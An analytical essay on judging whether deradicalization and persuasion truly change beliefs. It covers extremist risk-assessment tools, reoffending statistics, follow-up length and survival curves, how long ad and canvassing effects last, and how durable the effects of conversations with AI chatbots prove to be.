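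Officials had evidence that contradicted the good impression Khan made, but they failed to collect enough to test the one Harbi Ali made. Neither case shows that most cooperative participants are lying. We know about these two men because they killed people, and there are no inquests into participants who cooperate sincerely.

After Khan's attack, the British government made lie-detector tests mandatory for terrorists on probation. In 2022 Basra still found no proven, reliable way to tell whether a participant was concealing extremist beliefs.

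### Structured professional judgment

The psychologist who assessed Khan used *structured professional judgment* rather than relying on his word or a general impression of him. In this method, a trained assessor uses interviews and records to work through a fixed list of factors, then decides on a final rating. The assessor doesn't use a formula, because the same factor can matter much more in one person's history than in another's.

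British prisons use the Extremism Risk Guidance, or ERG22+, which has 22 factors. They are grouped under engagement with an extremist cause, intent to cause harm and capability to do so. The assessor can also add anything else that seems relevant, which is why the name has a "plus". The assessor judges how far each factor is present and uses the results to explain how the person came to offend and what might lead them to offend again.

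VERA-2R, the Violent Extremism Risk Assessment, is similar but has 34 indicators. The assessor rates each one as low, moderate or high (Duits and Kempes, 2023, *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool*). Most concern risks, such as personal contact with extremists or commitment to an ideology that justifies violence. Six are protective, such as family support for nonviolence, and a high rating on these indicates lower risk. Eleven additional items cover criminal history, personal history and mental disorders. The assessor then judges the overall risk as low, moderate or high and describes how violence might come about.

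Duits and Kempes tested whether assessors agree by having two trained researchers independently rate the court files of 30 convicted Dutch terrorists. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the ratings match perfectly, and they call values below 0.40 poor and values of 0.75 or more excellent. The average across the indicators was 0.79, but agreement varied a great deal among the indicators closest to belief.

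| What the assessor rated | Two researchers | Same researcher, months later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment to an ideology that justifies violence | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Reinterpretation of the ideology | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Rejection of violence as a means | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Change in concept of the enemy | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| Overall risk | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The researcher who repeated her ratings of "change in concept of the enemy" was consistent, but two researchers reading the same files often disagreed. Apparently, assessors can each have a settled idea of what such a change looks like and still differ from one another. The figure of 0.31 is uncertain because it is based on only 30 files, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.60.

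The conditions of this study also made agreement more likely. Duits and Kempes told the second researcher which source the first had used for each rating, and both researchers scored an indicator as 0 if the file didn't mention it. Assessors may agree less in practice. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* reports agreement of 0.76 to 0.93 in research settings, on a scale that corrects for chance, but one of the two studies of assessors in the field found values as low as 0.47.

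There is less evidence that the tools measure the right thing. *Are tools that assess risk of violent radicalization fit for purpose* describes a study in which Powis and colleagues applied ERG22+ to 171 people convicted of Islamist extremist offenses. The factors as a whole had a fairly good internal consistency of 0.80, where 1 would mean that they all rose and fell together. But across the tools in the later review, the factors did not fall statistically into the groups that the designers had intended.

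No study in that review tested whether a tool could predict violence. Researchers found that another tool, TRAP-18, was good at distinguishing attackers from other extremists, with a pooled correlation of 0.62. But they already knew who had attacked, which makes warning signs easier to find. Khan's assessment was a prediction, and it came true, but a single case can't validate ERG22+. Validating it would require knowing how many other prisoners received the same rating and never hurt anyone.

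All the validation studies in the review used actual or planned violence as their outcome, and none used extremist attitudes, so even good results would not show that the tools can detect a change of belief.

### Why agreement between assessors is not enough

Suppose a prisoner tells a chaplain that he now rejects violence. The chaplain writes this down, a psychologist repeats it in a report, and both documents go into the prisoner's file. Two assessors then read the file and independently give him a high rating for "rejection of violence as a means". Their agreement shows that they read the file in the same way. Even if ten more assessors agreed, that wouldn't show that the prisoner was telling the truth, because everything they read goes back to one conversation with him.

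Repeated ratings have the same weakness. If an assessor rates a prisoner's rejection of violence as low one year and high the next, the prisoner may have changed his mind or may have learned what to say. Reliable scoring is worthwhile because it rules out a third explanation, that the assessor's standards changed, but it leaves open the more important question of whether the prisoner changed his mind.

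Researchers still need repeated measurements to study change, and few programs have collected them. The evaluators of PRISM in Australia obtained theirs by coding the staff's case notes. In Canada, the Organization for the Prevention of Violence developed its own method for tracking the progress of people in its intervention program and tried it out in a case study over time. In its account, published in 2025 by the British research center CREST, the organization acknowledges that programs without evidence are at a disadvantage when they compete for funding. Programs therefore have an interest in seeing progress, so someone outside the program should do at least some of the ratings.

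Another source of information, preferably one that the participant doesn't control, is more useful than another assessor. Police intelligence was such a source in Khan's case, and reoffending records can be too, though they have faults. Assessors can also spend more time with participants than Harbi Ali's mentor, who saw him once. In PAIRS, a French program, the initial assessment of jihadist inmates draws on about 25 hours of interviews. Staff also take participants to museums and the countryside, where they behave less guardedly than in an interview room.

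The way an interviewer asks also matters. Basra summarizes a British study of 75 terrorism suspects in which those whose interviewers listened and avoided accusations disclosed more than those whose interviewers confronted them. Who is asking may matter even more. In 2013 Indonesia's counterterrorism agency brought three well-known clerics from the Middle East into two prisons to argue against terrorism in a three-hour course. The prison service called the visits a success, but independent researchers who interviewed the detainees found no apparent effect.

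## What do reoffending rates reveal about belief?

Because participants' own accounts are hard to trust, deradicalization programs often point to what people did after release. Officials use *recidivism*, a return to offending, as a *proxy* for belief, meaning an easily observed outcome that stands in for the one that matters. Police and courts already record it, and a participant can't produce a good result just by saying the right things. Maiberg mentions the Unity Initiative, a British organization that claims to have reintegrated more than 50 released terrorist prisoners, none of whom reoffended.

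### What counts as reoffending

A recidivism rate depends heavily on the definition of recidivism. Silke and Morrison (2020), in *Re-Offending by Released Terrorist Prisoners*, compare the rules in the United States and China. American government statisticians count a new arrest, a new conviction or a return to prison within three years of release. Chinese law on ordinary crime requires two intentional offenses, each serious enough for a prison term, with the second within five years. A released prisoner whom the police arrest once and then let go is a recidivist under the American rule but not the Chinese one.

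Between January 2013 and December 2019, prisons in England and Wales released 196 terrorist prisoners, and courts convicted six of them (3%) of another terrorism-related offense. Usman Khan is not among the six because police shot him dead during his attack, so he could not be convicted. Silke and Morrison note that including him raises the rate to 3.6%. Sudesh Amman is not counted either, because he stabbed two people in London in February 2020, ten days after leaving prison and after the count had ended.

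The type of crime counted matters even more. In *Recidivism After Terrorism Convictions in Belgium*, Vande Velde and Mine (2026) followed 407 people after a first terrorism conviction. Only 2.5% were convicted of terrorism again, but 18.7% were convicted of some new offense. In about half of those cases, the first new offense was a traffic violation, which doesn't show whether the person still holds extremist beliefs. Vande Velde and Mine warn that reconviction offers "no insight" into deradicalization.

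### Who is in the count, and for how long

People in prison have little opportunity to reoffend, and the Belgian records don't include release dates. Leaders of terrorist groups had a lower reoffending rate than people who had only given material help, which Vande Velde and Mine attribute to the leaders' longer sentences. An evaluator who overlooked sentence length might conclude that leading a terrorist group lowers a person's risk of reoffending.

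Counts of released prisoners also leave out anyone who attacks while still in prison. *Terrorism's Second Act* (Beck, Hughes and Carmichael, 2026) describes Abdulrahman El Bahnasawy, who stabbed a corrections officer ten years into a 40-year sentence in the United States. A note found soon afterward described the stabbing as a terrorist attack for the Islamic State.

Reoffending rates also rise with time. The Belgian researchers collected data twice, four years apart, and 286 people were in both rounds. The number of reoffenders among them rose from 43 to 73, even though courts had acquitted two of the original 43 in the meantime. None of the 80 people convicted in 2022 or later had a recorded reoffense, largely because new cases take years to pass through the courts.

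### Former Guantánamo detainees

The United States uses intelligence instead of convictions to count returns to terrorism among people who left its detention camp at Guantánamo Bay. The latest figures, which run to October 2024, are in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of the Reengagement of Detainees Formerly Held at Guantanamo Bay, Cuba*. The summary lists 137 of 739 former detainees (18.5%) as confirmed to have re-engaged and another 97 (13.1%) as suspected. To confirm a case, officials need fingerprints, well-corroborated intelligence or similar information that makes direct involvement in terrorism more likely than not. They can list someone as suspected based on a plausible report that is unverified or comes from a single source.

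The combined rate is 31.7% if every suspicion is correct. In 2014 the New America Foundation, a think tank, applied stricter criteria and found at most 54 cases among 640 people, or 8.4%. "Re-engagement" may also be the wrong word for some cases, because courts had never convicted most of the detainees of anything, and some may have joined a terrorist group for the first time after they left.

The official definition deliberately excludes anti-American statements and propaganda, so a former detainee could write books against the United States and not be counted. This is reasonable for an agency trying to find people who plan attacks, but it makes the figure a poor measure of belief.

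The rate rose with time here too. A summary from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2012) listed 92 of the 532 people transferred before January 22, 2009 (17.3%) as confirmed cases at the end of 2011. By October 2024, the number had risen to 122 (22.9%). The rate was only 7.2% among those transferred later, but they had been out for less time, and the countries receiving them had agreed to security measures meant to prevent a return to terrorism. Their lower rate is therefore not evidence that they had moderated their views.

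### The Saudi graduates

Saudi officials at first claimed that nobody had reoffended after the country's counseling program. Prince Muhammed bin Nayef, who oversaw the program, later claimed that 1,400 participants had renounced their beliefs and gone home and that fewer than 35 had relapsed, according to Horgan and Braddock.

In February 2009 the government published a list of 85 wanted terrorists. Eleven of them had graduated from the program, according to Stern's *Deradicalization or Disengagement of Terrorists*. One of them, Said Ali al-Shihri, became deputy leader of al-Qaeda in Yemen.

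Critics could fairly cite these eleven men against the claim of a perfect record, but they are less than 1% of the 1,400, so the list doesn't contradict the prince's figure. The problem is that a rate counts every relapse equally, whether the man sends money to a militant or helps to run al-Qaeda in another country.

By December 2011, more than 5,000 participants had been released. Silke and Morrison report official estimates that between 2% and 20% of them had reoffended, or roughly 100 to 1,000 people. The officials often didn't explain how they had arrived at their numbers.

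### Why some studies find far higher rates

| People followed | What counts as a return | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 196 prisoners released in England and Wales | Conviction for terrorism | 3% |
| 407 people convicted of terrorism in Belgium | Conviction for terrorism | 2.5% |
| The same 407 | Conviction for any offense | 18.7% |
| 189 people supervised by Dutch probation officers | Any reoffending | 5.8% |
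| 739 former Guantánamo detainees | Confirmed by intelligence | 18.5% |
| The same 739 | Confirmed or suspected | 31.7% |
| 1,517 "security prisoners" in Israel | Recidivism within five years | 60.2% |
| 85 people described in terrorists' memoirs | Any return to terrorism | 61% |

The Israeli figure comes from an unusual group. Silke and Morrison point out that these prisoners had spent only 32 weeks in prison on average, some less than a week, and that an unknown number had not been convicted. Many may have been rioters or protesters.

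For *Returning to the Fight*, Mary Beth Altier, Emma Boyle and John Horgan analyzed 87 autobiographical accounts from more than 70 terrorist groups. They found that 52 of 85 people had gone back to terrorism after a break, a rate similar to that of ordinary criminals. People with long careers in terrorism have more to write about than those who were involved briefly, so they are more likely to write a memoir. A memoir may also cover several decades and include returns that the police never discovered.

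*The Threat from Europe's Jihadi Prisoners and Prison Leavers* cites research in which 60% of those who left France to fight in Afghanistan, Bosnia or Iraq between 1986 and 2011 committed a new terrorist offense on their return. A similar explanation may apply to this figure, since all of them had been committed enough to go to war abroad and some had been back for decades.

The high and low figures can therefore both be accurate. Court records include many people with a brief or marginal role, but miss returns to terrorism that never lead to a conviction. Memoirs reveal some of those returns, but mostly by people who were unlikely to quit. Neither kind of source gives a rate for terrorists in general.

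### Northern Ireland

The early-release scheme in Northern Ireland is the clearest evidence that people can stop offending without giving up their cause. It freed about 450 paramilitary prisoners under the 1998 peace agreement and did not try to change their beliefs. Horgan and Braddock cite a count in which 20 of the 450 had lost their release licenses and police had re-arrested 16 (3.6%) for terrorist-related activity. That re-arrest rate would be a good result for many deradicalization programs.

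Other counts differ, but all are low. Silke and Morrison report that by 2011 the authorities had recalled 23 of 453 prisoners, ten of them (2.2% of the 453) over alleged terrorism. A running total can't fall from 16 to 10, so one count presumably used arrests and the other the official grounds for recall. The Sentence Review Commissioners' *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) covers 27 years, in which the commissioners considered 23 suspended licenses and revoked 15. Seven of those 15 prisoners later obtained a new license.

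The researcher Shaun McDaid and his colleagues have studied loyalist paramilitaries, who fought to keep Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom. In the University of Huddersfield's *NI former paramilitaries can help deter future generations*, he argues that former paramilitaries "weren't actually deradicalised at all". They supported the peace process because they concluded that ending the conflict would be more beneficial than continuing it. Former prisoners from the Provisional IRA, on the republican side, also deny abandoning their ideology.

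These people changed their minds about whether violence was still worthwhile. But a man can decide it no longer is and still believe his side was right to kill. The 3.6% figure doesn't distinguish him from someone who regrets everything he did.

Recall figures also don't show which side's beliefs had changed more. According to Hansard (2005), the record of the British parliament, 15 of the first 19 people recalled to prison were loyalists and four were republicans. Fewer republicans may have been recalled because their organizations had better discipline, rather than because they had become less attached to a united Ireland.

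All the released prisoners had good reason to stay out of trouble. Anyone who broke the conditions of his license could expect to serve the rest of his old sentence as well as any new one. The same applied if his organization broke its ceasefire, which gave its leaders a reason to control their members.

The official rate may also be too low. The commission that monitored the ceasefires identified the groups behind murders but not those behind the far more numerous nonfatal shootings and assaults. Horgan and Braddock think members of groups supposedly on ceasefire probably carried out some of these attacks.

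Sri Lanka's low rate has a similar explanation. In 2015, about 100 of the roughly 12,000 Tamil Tigers who had been in rehabilitation (less than 1%) were back in prison. Most former members might have stayed out of prison regardless of whether rehabilitation changed their beliefs, because they had no armed movement to rejoin and the army had a large presence in the areas the Tigers had once held.

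### Changed beliefs and new offenses

Officials also report that some people return to violence even after their beliefs change. Hamoud al-Hitar, the judge who ran Yemen's religious debates, said that half of the Houthi rebel movement's followers who took part were "convinced with the talks" but that "other factors" made them return to violence. He had an interest in blaming other factors, and nobody could check what the men believed. Still, someone who now thinks a rebellion is wrong may rejoin it because his brothers are fighting or because he needs the pay.

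Many people join armed groups for reasons other than ideology. CREST's *12 Lessons from Northern Ireland*, based on interviews from the 1980s and 1990s, concludes that family and friends drew people in, and that involvement came before ideology. Stern reports that 78% of 25,000 suspected insurgents and terrorists held in Iraq in 2007 were unemployed, and argues that for some people "jihad" can be a job. Someone who joined for such reasons may return to the group even after giving up its ideology.

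Former fighters can also turn to ordinary crime. In Colombia, nearly 17% of the gang members captured in 2006 and 2007 had previously demobilized from an armed group. The share of all former fighters who joined gangs, which would be closer to a reoffending rate, could still be tiny. Some of those who joined may have lost all interest in politics but still had their skill with weapons.

Belief still seems to make some difference. *Returning to the Fight* found that people with radical beliefs and ties to active terrorists were more likely to go back to fighting, while marriage, children and jobs generally gave little protection in the short term. In a later paper with the same main title, Altier (2021) also lists deep ideological commitment among the factors that make a return more likely. However, a memoirist who went back to fighting may remember his earlier commitment as stronger than it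 was.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Even if belief strongly affects reoffending, a program could change many minds without visibly changing the reoffending rate. Suppose 5% of people who keep their extremist beliefs reoffend, compared with 1% of those who give them up. The expected rate would be 5% for a program that changes nobody's mind and 3% for one that changes half of its participants' minds. Among 100 graduates, that is a difference of two people, which chance could easily produce or hide.

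A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each participant has a probability $p$ of reoffending, independently of the others, the probability that none of $n$ participants reoffends is $(1-p)^n$. For 100 participants and a true rate of 3%, this is:

$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$$

A program with a true reoffending rate of 3% would have no reoffenders among 100 graduates about one time in 20. So by the usual 95% standard, finding no reoffenders among 100 people can't rule out a true rate of up to about 3%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of participants, or about 6% for 50 people.

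That is twice the 3% reconviction rate in England and Wales. If the Unity Initiative had worked with 50 typical prisoners and had no effect on them, there would still have been about a 22% chance that none of them reoffended.

Comparing two groups takes far more people. For reoffending rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number needed in each group is approximately:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

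The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the study's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. To detect a fall from 5% to 2.5%, an evaluator needs about 900 people in each group, more than most programs have treated. If the rate starts at 2.5%, as in Belgium, detecting a fall by half takes about 1,840 people per group, but Belgian courts convicted only 657 people of terrorism between 2006 and 2024. Saudi Arabia and Sri Lanka are among the few countries whose programs have treated enough people for such a trial.

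Counting all crimes gives evaluators more cases of reoffending to study, but it doesn't specifically measure a return to terrorism. Vande Velde and Mine had only ten terrorist reoffenders, too few to analyze separately, so they looked for predictors of any new conviction. They caution against treating these as predictors of a return to terrorism because traffic offenses heavily influenced the results.

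### When behavior is what matters

A government might reply that it wants to prevent attacks and doesn't need to know what former prisoners think. Horgan and Braddock take a similar view in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Current De-Radicalization Initiatives* (2009). They found that the programs rarely aimed at deradicalization and mostly tried to reduce the risk that participants would return to terrorism. They also reject the assumption that attitudes have to change before behavior can.

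This reply is right if the question is whether people can safely be released, provided the conditions that keep them peaceful are likely to last. Peter Mandelson, a former Northern Ireland secretary, conceded that some freed prisoners would do wrong but defended the release scheme because the great majority had not reoffended. He didn't need to show that they had given up their political beliefs, and a peace agreement that required them to do so might never have been signed.

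A low reoffending rate is weak evidence of changed beliefs when conditions may change. Thomas Renard studied 557 people convicted of jihadist terrorism in Belgium and found 27 confirmed or suspected cases of a return to terrorism. Of these, 24 involved at least one offense linked to the war in Syria. Eighteen of the 27 people had been involved in terrorism before that war began in 2011. An evaluator who checked on those 18 in 2010 might have found them peaceful and credited their prisons or families, when some of them simply had no war to join.

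Beliefs also matter when a government decides whether to fund religious counseling, because a low reoffending rate may instead be due to the jobs and police supervision that graduates receive. Similarly, a donation or signature recorded in an AI experiment may not reflect a changed belief, since people can give or sign for other reasons.

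## How long must a follow-up last?

People can return to terrorism after an evaluator has stopped watching, as Belgium's experience with the war in Syria shows. The *follow-up horizon* is the time between the end of an intervention and the last measurement. A follow-up does not cover what happens after that last measurement, so the choice of horizon can decide whether a program looks successful.

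### Horizons for extremist offenders

The panels that oversee Channel in Britain review a case six and twelve months after closing it. Studies of reconviction usually follow people for longer, but often for different lengths of time within the same study. In the count of terrorist prisoners in England and Wales, the first people released had nearly seven years to reoffend, and the last had hardly any time.

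Basra recommends following prison programs for more than five years and interviewing many participants and practitioners, but notes that researchers rarely achieve this. Exit programs have existed long enough for such follow-up, since CREST dates the first ones to 1996 in Norway and 1998 in Sweden. One difficulty is that a program often has to demonstrate results before the authorities will release anyone, so its staff rely on participants' attitudes and conduct in prison.

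Even a five-year follow-up would have been too short for Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered Sir David Amess seven years after his school referred him. But if every evaluation took seven years, many programs would have changed their staff and methods before anyone knew whether the old ones worked.

### People who have not reoffended yet

Most people in a follow-up have not reoffended when it ends, but some will later. Statisticians call these people's records *censored* because the evaluator knows that a person went, say, two years without reoffending, but not what happened next. The Belgians convicted of terrorism in 2022 or later all have censored records.

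A *survival curve* makes use of incomplete records. It gives the share of a group that has not reoffended by each point after release. The evaluator divides the follow-up into periods and, in each one, counts only the people whose records cover it. If $n_i$ people are under observation in period $i$ and $d_i$ of them reoffend, the share $S$ that has still not reoffended after $k$ periods is:

$$S(k) = \prod_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

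In this invented example, 200 graduates of a program and 200 comparable prisoners left prison on different dates. When the study ended, some had been out for six years, some for four and some for two.

| Years since release | Graduates observed | Reoffended | Share with no reoffense | Others observed | Reoffended | Share with no reoffense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | 200 | 4 | 98.0% | 200 | 16 | 92.0% |
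| 3–4 | 150 | 9 | 92.1% | 140 | 7 | 87.4% |
| 5–6 | 100 | 10 | 82.9% | 100 | 5 | 83.0% |

An estimated 82.9% of the graduates (0.98 × 0.94 × 0.90) go six years without reoffending, so 17.1% reoffend. Dividing their 23 reoffenders by 200 gives only 11.5%, which is too low because it treats people who have been out for two years as if they had completed six.

After two years, 2% of the graduates and 8% of the others have reoffended, so the program seems to have cut reoffending by three quarters. After six years, about 17% of both groups have. The program delayed reoffending but didn't prevent it, perhaps because graduates had help with housing and work at first. A delay has some value, but a government that wanted permanent change would be wrong to declare success after two years.

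The calculation assumes that people who left prison recently will reoffend at the same rates as those who left earlier. That assumption can fail if a new war starts, if supervision becomes stricter, or if people disappear from the records because they have gone abroad to fight.

### Advertising, opinion pieces and conversations at the door

A belief can weaken gradually, whereas reoffending happens on a particular date, so persuasion researchers measure the size of an effect several times. They have found effects that vanish within a week and others that last for months.

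The effects of television advertising can fade within a week. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, tested about $2 million of advertising for Rick Perry's re-election campaign for governor of Texas. They randomly assigned when the ads would start in 18 media markets and how many television ads each market would get, according to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by the research center J-PAL. Interviewers surveyed voters every day. Television ads raised Perry's support by 4.73 percentage points in the week they aired, but a week later the effect was −0.17 points, or practically nothing. Washington Monthly's *HuffPo's Jason Linkins asks* (2012) quotes the first figure as the effect of 1,000 "gross rating points", a volume at which the average viewer sees the ads about ten times.

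*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) estimated how fast the effects of campaign ads faded by linking records of where the ads aired to surveys of voters. The effects halved about every four days in the 2000 presidential election, and every one to two days in the 2006 races for governor and Congress. These estimates are less secure than the Texas results because they don't come from a randomized experiment.

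If the half-life $h$ stayed constant, the effect after time $t$ would be:

$$\text{Effect}(t) = \text{Effect}(\text{immediately after}) \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}$$

Hill and colleagues still found a small effect of the presidential ads after six weeks, although a half-life of four days would have left less than a thousandth of the original effect by then. Apparently, most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer.

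Newspaper opinion pieces kept a larger share of their effect. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, gave 3,571 people online either one of five libertarian op-eds or nothing to read. They measured opinions immediately, after 10 days and after 30 days. The immediate effect averaged 0.52 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), according to *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*. About half of the effect remained after 10 days, and it hardly shrank between then and day 30. An evaluator with only the first two measurements might have assumed a half-life of 10 days and predicted that an eighth of the effect would remain after 30.

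Coppock and colleagues suggest that an op-ed both gives readers information and brings certain considerations to mind, and that only the second effect wears off. Of their participants, 84% answered the second survey and 69% the third. Dropping out was not significantly linked to what people had read, but the later results cover only those who stayed. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, paid the participants and employed two of the researchers, and its scholars wrote four of the op-eds, but it agreed in advance that the researchers could publish whatever they found.

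Door-to-door conversations have produced some of the most durable effects. In an experiment by Broockman and Kalla (2016), canvassers talked with 501 Miami-area voters for about ten minutes, either about transgender people or, in the control group, about recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, canvassers asked voters to recall being judged for being different and to compare that with what transgender people go through. The voters then took seemingly unrelated online surveys that began three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months after the visit. The treatment group rated transgender people about 10 points more warmly than the control group did on a 0–100 scale, and it remained more accepting in every survey.

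In the six-week survey, Broockman and Kalla also tested resistance by showing everyone an ad attacking laws that protect transgender people from discrimination. Support for such a law fell in both groups but stayed 0.40 points higher in the treatment group, on a scale from −3 to +3. By the three-month survey, the ad's effect had disappeared, but the treatment group was still 0.30 points ahead. The conversation's effect had therefore outlasted the ad's in the same people, although neither the 0.40 nor the 0.30 difference would quite pass the usual two-sided test of significance.

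*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) found smaller effects in an experiment on attitudes to unauthorized immigrants. Canvassers reached 2,374 voters in Tennessee and California. Some voters heard arguments and also exchanged personal stories with a canvasser who avoided judging them. Their support for policies favorable to immigrants was higher by 0.11 standard deviations after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after about four and a half months. Arguments without the stories had no detectable effect.

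The last of those figures is 73% of the first, but in both canvassing experiments the first survey came days after the conversation. If half of the effect had vanished by then, as might happen with an op-ed, the researchers would not have seen it. Their results therefore can't be compared directly with retention in a study that asks people for their opinions as soon as the conversation ends.

### Follow-up data that were too stable

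Michael LaCour and Donald Green had reported even more durable change in *Science* in 2014. They wrote that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser improved voters' feelings toward gay people for more than a year. Broockman and Kalla were impressed and began a similar study in May 2015, but a notably smaller share of people agreed to take their survey. They called the survey firm they believed LaCour had used, and the firm said it had never heard of the project.

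They then examined the data with a colleague and described their findings in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015). Participants had supposedly rated their feelings on a 0–100 scale, on which people's answers normally vary a good deal from one survey to the next. But in the control group of the second experiment, answers from different surveys had correlations of 0.93 to 0.97. The changes that did occur looked like random noise. In the first survey, 231 of the 1,203 people in that group chose exactly 50, the midpoint, but no more than 34 did so in any later survey. A person's change in one survey also had almost no relation to their change in the next, whereas someone whose feelings have really warmed would usually still feel warmer the next time.

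Broockman and colleagues could reproduce the pattern by taking answers from a 2012 national survey and adding random numbers, so the data were apparently fabricated. Green asked *Science* to retract the article and reported that LaCour had confessed to misdescribing at least some of the data collection. In Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016), Kalla and Broockman explain that the retraction left the original hypothesis unproven rather than disproved. Their Miami experiment later supported the hypothesis for a different prejudice, but over three months instead of a year.

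### Influence that grows with delay

The effect of persuasion can grow over time. During World War II, Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield surveyed American soldiers either five days or nine weeks after some of them had watched an army propaganda film. The difference between those who had seen the film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks. Psychologists call this delayed increase a *sleeper effect*. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled the research on it.

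The effect usually involves a reason to distrust the message, which psychologists call a *discounting cue*. Suppose a detainee hears a strong argument against violence from a cleric on the government's payroll and dismisses it because of who is paying. Months later he remembers the argument without thinking of the cleric, and finds it convincing. Early researchers thought people forgot the source, but their participants could still remember it, so they proposed that the source and the argument become less closely linked in memory. Pratkanis and colleagues later ran 17 experiments and found the effect mostly when people learned about the source after the message. They proposed that the source's influence fades faster than the message's.

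A 1973 review judged the sleeper effect so unreliable that researchers might as well assume it didn't exist. Kumkale and Albarracín found that it does occur under certain conditions. Persuasion grew over time when the arguments and the discounting cue (a reason to distrust the message) both had a strong initial impact. It grew more when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when the cue came after the message. A chatbot that revealed only at the end that a political campaign was paying for it might meet these conditions, but most conversations probably don't.

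Other changes can look like a sleeper effect. If a message annoys people and they first move away from its position, their return to their old opinion will look like growing persuasion. A control group surveyed at the same times would reveal both this and any general drift in opinion. Retention is of little use here because the immediate effect may be close to zero.

### What makes a change last

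Hill and colleagues explain the two speeds of decay by two ways of forming an opinion. People who expect to need an opinion weigh each argument as they encounter it and remember their overall judgment, which can last after they forget the arguments. People who are paying less attention form an opinion when asked, from whatever comes to mind, so it may change as soon as the message is hard to recall. Few people think carefully about political messages, so most of the effect is short-lived.

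An experiment by Chong and Druckman on attitudes to urban growth fits this account. Most participants' opinions had largely drifted back after 21 days, but the few who scored highest on a test of how much they like to think kept their new ones. Personal relevance can also help new opinions last, by giving people a reason to think. The Miami canvassers told voters they might have to vote on the law, and asked them to explain their views and describe their own experiences. This may be why the effect lasted, but Broockman and Kalla did not test the explanation. Hill and colleagues caution that only a few studies link careful thought to persistence, and that some of these have problems.

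Arguments can still influence people's opinions after they have been forgotten. In a study by Lodge and colleagues, participants read about invented candidates all at once, and their ratings reflected all the positions they had read, including those they could no longer recall. But when Mitchell spread the positions over several weeks, participants' ratings depended mainly on the latest one.

Hill and colleagues argue that a steady flow of communication afterward can sustain an effect that would otherwise disappear. For example, a presidential debate may seem to have a lasting effect because the news media keep discussing who won. Similarly, a released prisoner may hold on to his new views while he sees a mentor every week, then lose them when the meetings stop and he talks only to his old friends.

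### Choosing a horizon

The length of a follow-up should depend on the decision that the belief might affect. If a campaign's chatbot talks with voters three weeks before an election, the important measurement is three weeks later. A survey the next day could greatly overstate the chatbot's influence on the result, and one a year later could miss it entirely. Hill and colleagues found that short-lived advertising effects carried over into votes in 2000, and that ads from the final week accounted for about half of the effect that remained on Election Day.

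For a released prisoner, the length of follow-up should depend mostly on when supervision ends. If a court orders two years of supervision, a two-year follow-up covers only the period when he has a mentor's support and might be deterred by a probation officer. To learn whether it is safe to end supervision after two years, evaluators have to follow earlier participants well past that point, perhaps for another two years or more. No follow-up is long enough to show that people will never return to violence, so evaluators can only report how long participants have gone without doing so.

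Officials often have to decide before a long follow-up would end. A parole board can't wait six years to see how a prisoner turns out, but it can use the survival curve of earlier graduates, as long as the program and the political situation haven't changed much.

Evaluators also can't tell from a single late measurement whether an effect is still shrinking. Coppock and colleagues could tell that the decay had slowed only because they surveyed people on both day 10 and day 30. Evaluators need at least two follow-ups, the last no earlier than the decision. If the effect is still shrinking between the last two, evaluators have no good reason to expect it to last beyond the final one.

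## How much of the change produced by AI has lasted?

Researchers have surveyed people again one week to ten months after a conversation with AI, and the share of the effect that remained ranged from nearly all to very little. In the best-known study, people who had discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot doubted it as much two months later as they did right after the conversation. Changes in political opinions have faded much more, with about 40% of the effect left after one month in one study and 14% after five to ten months in another.

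### Conspiracy theories after two months

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it was true. The 774 people in the first experiment had all given a rating of at least 50.

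About 60% of participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model. Its prompt included their reasons for believing the theory and an instruction to argue against it. The others discussed a neutral subject with the model, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. The debunking conversations took 8.4 minutes on average and lowered belief in the theory by 16.8 points more than the neutral ones.

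Ten days later 631 people answered again, and two months later 529 (68%) did. Belief had barely moved since the end of the conversation, with an estimated change at two months of 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −2.24 to 2.31). The treatment group had also become more doubtful about conspiracy theories that the chatbot had not discussed. For theories that participants had believed at the start, this effect was about 6.1 points at first and 5.3 points two months later, so roughly 88% of it remained.

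Dropout could have affected these results if the chatbot had persuaded the people who left less than those who stayed. The two groups lost almost the same share of participants, and in the treatment group those who left had started with about the same level of belief as those who stayed, but neither fact rules this out. Costello and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis assuming that the 14% of participants they counted as not completing the follow-up had gone back to their original belief. The effect was still 12.7 points. If everyone missing at two months had gone back, and everyone else had kept the full effect, about two thirds of it would remain.

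### Political opinions after a month

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* surveyed British adults again one month after they had discussed a political issue with GPT-4o. For one chat, 36% of the immediate effect remained, and for another, 42%. The immediate effect was about 10 points, judging by how far it exceeded the effect of a 200-word message that GPT-4o wrote for other participants. About 4 points therefore remained after a month, a little over half of the written message's immediate effect.

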